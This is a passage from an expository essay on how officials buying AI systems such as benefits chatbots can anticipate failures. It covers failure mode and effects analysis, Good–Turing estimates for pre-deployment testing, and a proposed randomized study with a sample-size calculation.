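Engineers and hospitals often use a more systematic method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team maps the steps of a process and lists what could go wrong at each step. Members then score each possible failure, usually from 1 to 10, on how severe it would be, how likely it is and how hard it would be to detect, and multiply the three scores to get a priority number.

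Multiplying severity, likelihood and detection scores to set priorities is questionable because it can rank a frequent nuisance equal to a rare disaster. A failure with a severity of 3, a likelihood of 8 and a detection score of 8 gets a priority of 192, and so does one with a severity of 8, a likelihood of 3 and the same detection score.

The bigger problem is that teams leave out some kinds of failure. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics. They compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over the previous few years. Nine were of kinds that neither team had listed, and seven of those were missed doses, the most common problem in the reports.

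*Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) describes a similar check at a British cancer centre. A team of seven spent about 30 hours in total analysing radiotherapy for lung cancer and listed 36 failure modes. Of 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years, 13 didn't match anything on the list. Nine of those 13 were fairly mundane problems with delays or appointment times. Both studies are small and depend on what staff chose to report.

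Even so, these professionals were analysing their own daily work, and they overlooked things that had already gone wrong in their hospitals. Experts who list the ways a new AI system could fail will probably miss more. Researchers who use such a list to score an official should first check it against incident reports. The cancer centre's team added four failure modes after doing this.

### Independent testing

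A test can reveal failures that neither the official nor the experts imagined, but the tester has to decide when to stop. A classic statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the failures found so far to estimate how likely the next session is to produce a new kind:

$$\text{chance of a new kind of failure} \approx \frac{\text{kinds of failure seen exactly once}}{\text{sessions tested}}$$

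If 20 kinds of failure each occur only once in 1,000 trial conversations with a chatbot, the chance that the next conversation will produce a new kind is about 2%. When many kinds of failure have occurred only once, there are probably more to find.

The estimated chance of a new kind of failure becomes unreliable if testers keep checking it and stop as soon as they like the answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often testers check it. The researchers tried the method on records of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 categories of failure with the help of an AI judge. With accurate labels for every session, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance was below 10%.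 A version that relied more on a cheap automated judge needed 896 accurate labels but 8,943 sessions.

A large vendor could manage this more easily than a small city could. The limit also covers only how often new failures will occur, not how much harm they will do. A wrong answer that causes one family in 10,000 to lose its home would hardly change the limit. The test sessions have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and someone has to recognise a failure when it happens. A tester who never thinks about overpayments won't count one as a failure.

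Testing also doesn't remove the need for an informed overseer. Someone has to ask for the test, pay for it and notice when the results are worrying. Cities that can't try a system before signing a contract may not get a useful test unless an official knows enough to insist on a trial period.

### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could test whether questioning overseers works by randomly assigning approval panels to different kinds of preparation. *An Audit Partner-Led Field Intervention in Fraud Brainstorming* is a useful precedent because its participants were working auditors. The researchers gave some audit partners guidance on leading discussions about fraud. Those partners' teams identified more fraud risks and changed some of their planned responses.

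Suppose the researchers recruit panels that are about to buy benefits chatbots. Before the study begins, independent testers try the products and fix the list of failure modes that matter, so that nobody can adjust it later to fit the results. One group of panels follows its usual procedure. A second gets a standard briefing on the whole list, a third does a premortem, and a fourth has individual interviews followed by a briefing on its own gaps. The last three should take about the same time, because otherwise any benefit might come from spending longer on the decision.

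A cheaper first stage could use invented purchases, with weaknesses planted in the vendor's documents like the errors in the medical reports. Some of the products should be good, because otherwise a panel that rejected everything would appear to perform best.

For real purchases, people who don't know which preparation each panel received would count the useful conditions in its contract. Suppose panels normally include 3 of 8 important safeguards, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.5, and the researchers want to detect an improvement $\delta$ of one safeguard. To have an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

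$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 2.25}{1} \approx 36$$

panels in each group, or 144 altogether. That is ambitious but possible, given that hundreds of public organisations have used the GovAI Coalition's form.

Later incidents would be much harder to study. If 10% of purchases led to a serious incident and better preparation halved that, each group would need more than 430 panels, by a similar calculation. Reported incidents could also mislead, because a panel that has learned to look for failures will probably find more of them. The researchers could address both problems by checking the same number of conversations from every chatbot, say 500, and comparing the rates of harmful errors.

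If panels that had interviews did no better than panels given the standard briefing, cities could skip the interviews and circulate the list. If premortems did as well as interviews, cities would probably choose premortems because they are cheaper. If officials learned about the gaps in their understanding but signed the same contracts as everyone else, it would make more sense to spend the money on independent testers, or to give officials more power to refuse contracts.
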